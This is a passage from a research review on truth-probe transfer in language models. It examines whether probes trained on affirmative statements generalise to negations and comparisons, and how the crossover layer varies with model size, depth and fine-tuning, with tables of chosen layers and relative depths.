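They report consistently strong transfer among affirmative city statements, negated ones and conjunctions in all of their models, with or without an instruction to judge the statement. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this comparison covers relative depths from 0.6 to 0.9, all after the reversal, and the range is probably similar for the other models. Gemma-2-2b has less than a third as many parameters as Llama-2-7B, the model in which Bao and colleagues' probes failed on every topic, but it is newer and may be no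 less capable. Bao and colleagues also read Llama-2-7B at a relative depth of about 0.4, so depth alone could explain the different results.

Poulis and colleagues' result covers only one topic, cities, and one sentence template. Cities may be an easy case, and transfer that is strong on cities in a small model could still fail on scientific facts or inventors.

Size is not sufficient either. LLaMA-30b has 33 billion parameters, yet Levinstein and Herrmann's classifier scored well below 50% on negated facts using its activations. This was true even in the last layers, well after $t_G$ should have overtaken $t_P$, so neither capability nor depth explains the result well. Levinstein and Herrmann used more varied sentences than the city statements, took activations from the last word instead of the full stop, and trained a neural network classifier on other topics. Any of these differences could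 have contributed. It is also possible that $t_G$ never overtakes $t_P$ for such sentences in the original LLaMA models.

Models of similar size can differ greatly. The reversal ends before the halfway point in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but is still present two thirds of the way through the base versions of Laubrock's two models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Fine-tuning removed the reversal in those two, but in Bao and colleagues' table it made a difference only to Llama-3.1-70B, which gained one topic. Llama-2-7B-Chat did no better than its base version. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo 2 and Apertus suggest that training matters at least as much as size.

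### Number comparisons in three sizes of LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so differences between model generations do not confound the comparison. They plotted their number comparisons at one layer per model.

Replacing "larger" with "smaller" flips the truth of a comparison but doesn't change the order of its numbers, so the correlation between a feature for that order and truth reverses. The same happens to a feature for the association between a city and its country when "not" is added.

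| Model | What the plot shows |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | clusters by surface features, such as the word "eighty" |
| LLaMA-2-13B | true and false separate in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" |
| LLaMA-2-70B | true and false separate along a common direction |

Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models represent more general concepts. In their account, small models represent surface features, medium-sized ones represent something like close association or accurate recall, and large ones represent something closer to truth. They suggest more tentatively that a single model may follow the same progression across its layers.

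A plot from one layer cannot separate the effect of model size from that of depth, because a larger model might show a common direction only because that layer comes later in its processing. The topic of the statements also matters. At layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B, the truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations are already aligned, but the directions for "larger" and "smaller" comparisons are still opposite. The model therefore has no single level of abstraction at that layer, and the comparisons might align in later layers.

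The plots also show only the strongest directions, so they could leave out a weaker common direction in the two smaller models. A common direction doesn't require 70 billion parameters, since Bürger and colleagues found that both kinds of comparison separate correctly along $t_G$ in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, which is smaller than LLaMA-2-13B but newer.

Probe results broadly agree with the plots. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth* reports that truth probes seem to generalise better in the larger LLaMA-2 models. The comment is about transfer between datasets in general, and negation is only one case of that. Together with Bao and colleagues' result for the two Llama-3.1 Instruct models, it makes it likely that model size has some effect on transfer, but not that the crossover comes earlier in larger models.

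### Does the change come earlier in larger models?

The layers researchers chose give some indication of how a model's processing of truth shifts with size. The next table converts them to relative depths. Each is the layer where true and false statements separate best, which may be before or after the crossover.

| Model | Source | Chosen layer | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Bao and colleagues | 12 | 32 | 0.38 |
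| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Bao and colleagues | 13 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Llama-2-13B, both versions | Bao and colleagues | 13 | 40 | 0.33 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Bürger and colleagues | 14 | 40 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Bürger and colleagues | 12 | 32 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bao and colleagues | 12 | 32 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Bao and colleagues | 13 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, both versions | Bao and colleagues | 33 | 80 | 0.41 |
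| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | Bao and colleagues | 13 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | Bürger and colleagues | 13 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | Bürger and colleagues | 16 | 28 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-27B-Instruct | Bürger and colleagues | about 20 | 46 | 0.43 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Bao and colleagues number the layers from 0, and numbering them from 1 would raise their relative depths by 0.01 to 0.03. The two studies also disagree by one layer on Llama-2-13B-Chat. The chosen layer is less meaningful for Llama-2-7B than for the other models, because most topics showed hardly any separation in it.

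Apart from Gemma-7B, all relative depths lie between 0.33 and 0.43, and there is no consistent trend with size. Llama-2-13B peaks a little earlier than Llama-2-7B. Llama-3.1-70B peaks at the same relative depth as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and slightly later than the base 8B model. Gemma-2-27B peaks earlier than Gemma-7B, but it belongs to a later generation.

Whether a larger model handles negation "earlier" also depends on whether depth is measured in layers or as a fraction of the network's total layers (relative depth). Combining a claim with "not" might take a fixed number of layers, so that a deeper network would finish at a smaller relative depth, or a deeper network might spread the same work over more layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the crossover falls between layers 12 and 16 of 32. If Llama-3.1-70B needed the same number of layers, its crossover would also fall between layers 12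 and 16, at a relative depth of 0.15 to 0.20. If the work spread out in proportion to the network's depth, the crossover would fall between layers 30 and 40.

The best layer moves from 12 or 13 in the 8B model to 33 in the 70B model, which suggests that processing spreads over more layers in larger models. The two versions of Llama-2 suggest the opposite, since their best layer stays at 12 or 13 even though one has eight more layers than the other. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the best layer isn't the crossover.

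Llama-3.1-70B's success at layer 33 fits both predictions. If handling negation takes a fixed number of layers, the crossover would come near 0.2 of the model's depth, well before layer 33. If the processing spreads over more layers in a deeper model, the crossover would come between layers 30 and 40. Layer 33 could then be just past it for most topics, which would also explain the base version's one failure. The predictions differ most clearly at layers 18 to 28, where a probe trained on affirmative statements should already rank negated statements correctly under the first prediction but still rank them backwards under the second.

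Poulis and colleagues' experiments go up to 9 billion parameters. Their written comparison of the four models covers task difficulty and the effect of instructions, but not the depth at which the reversal ends. Qwen3-32B, the larger model in *Social Priors*, has a $t_G$ that works for both polarities at layer 49 of 64. But a direction fitted to both polarities at one late layer doesn't show at which layer an affirmative probe would have started to work. The evidence that larger models handle negation better at a chosen layer is therefore moderate, but these experiments don't directly support the claim that larger models reach the crossover at a smaller relative depth.
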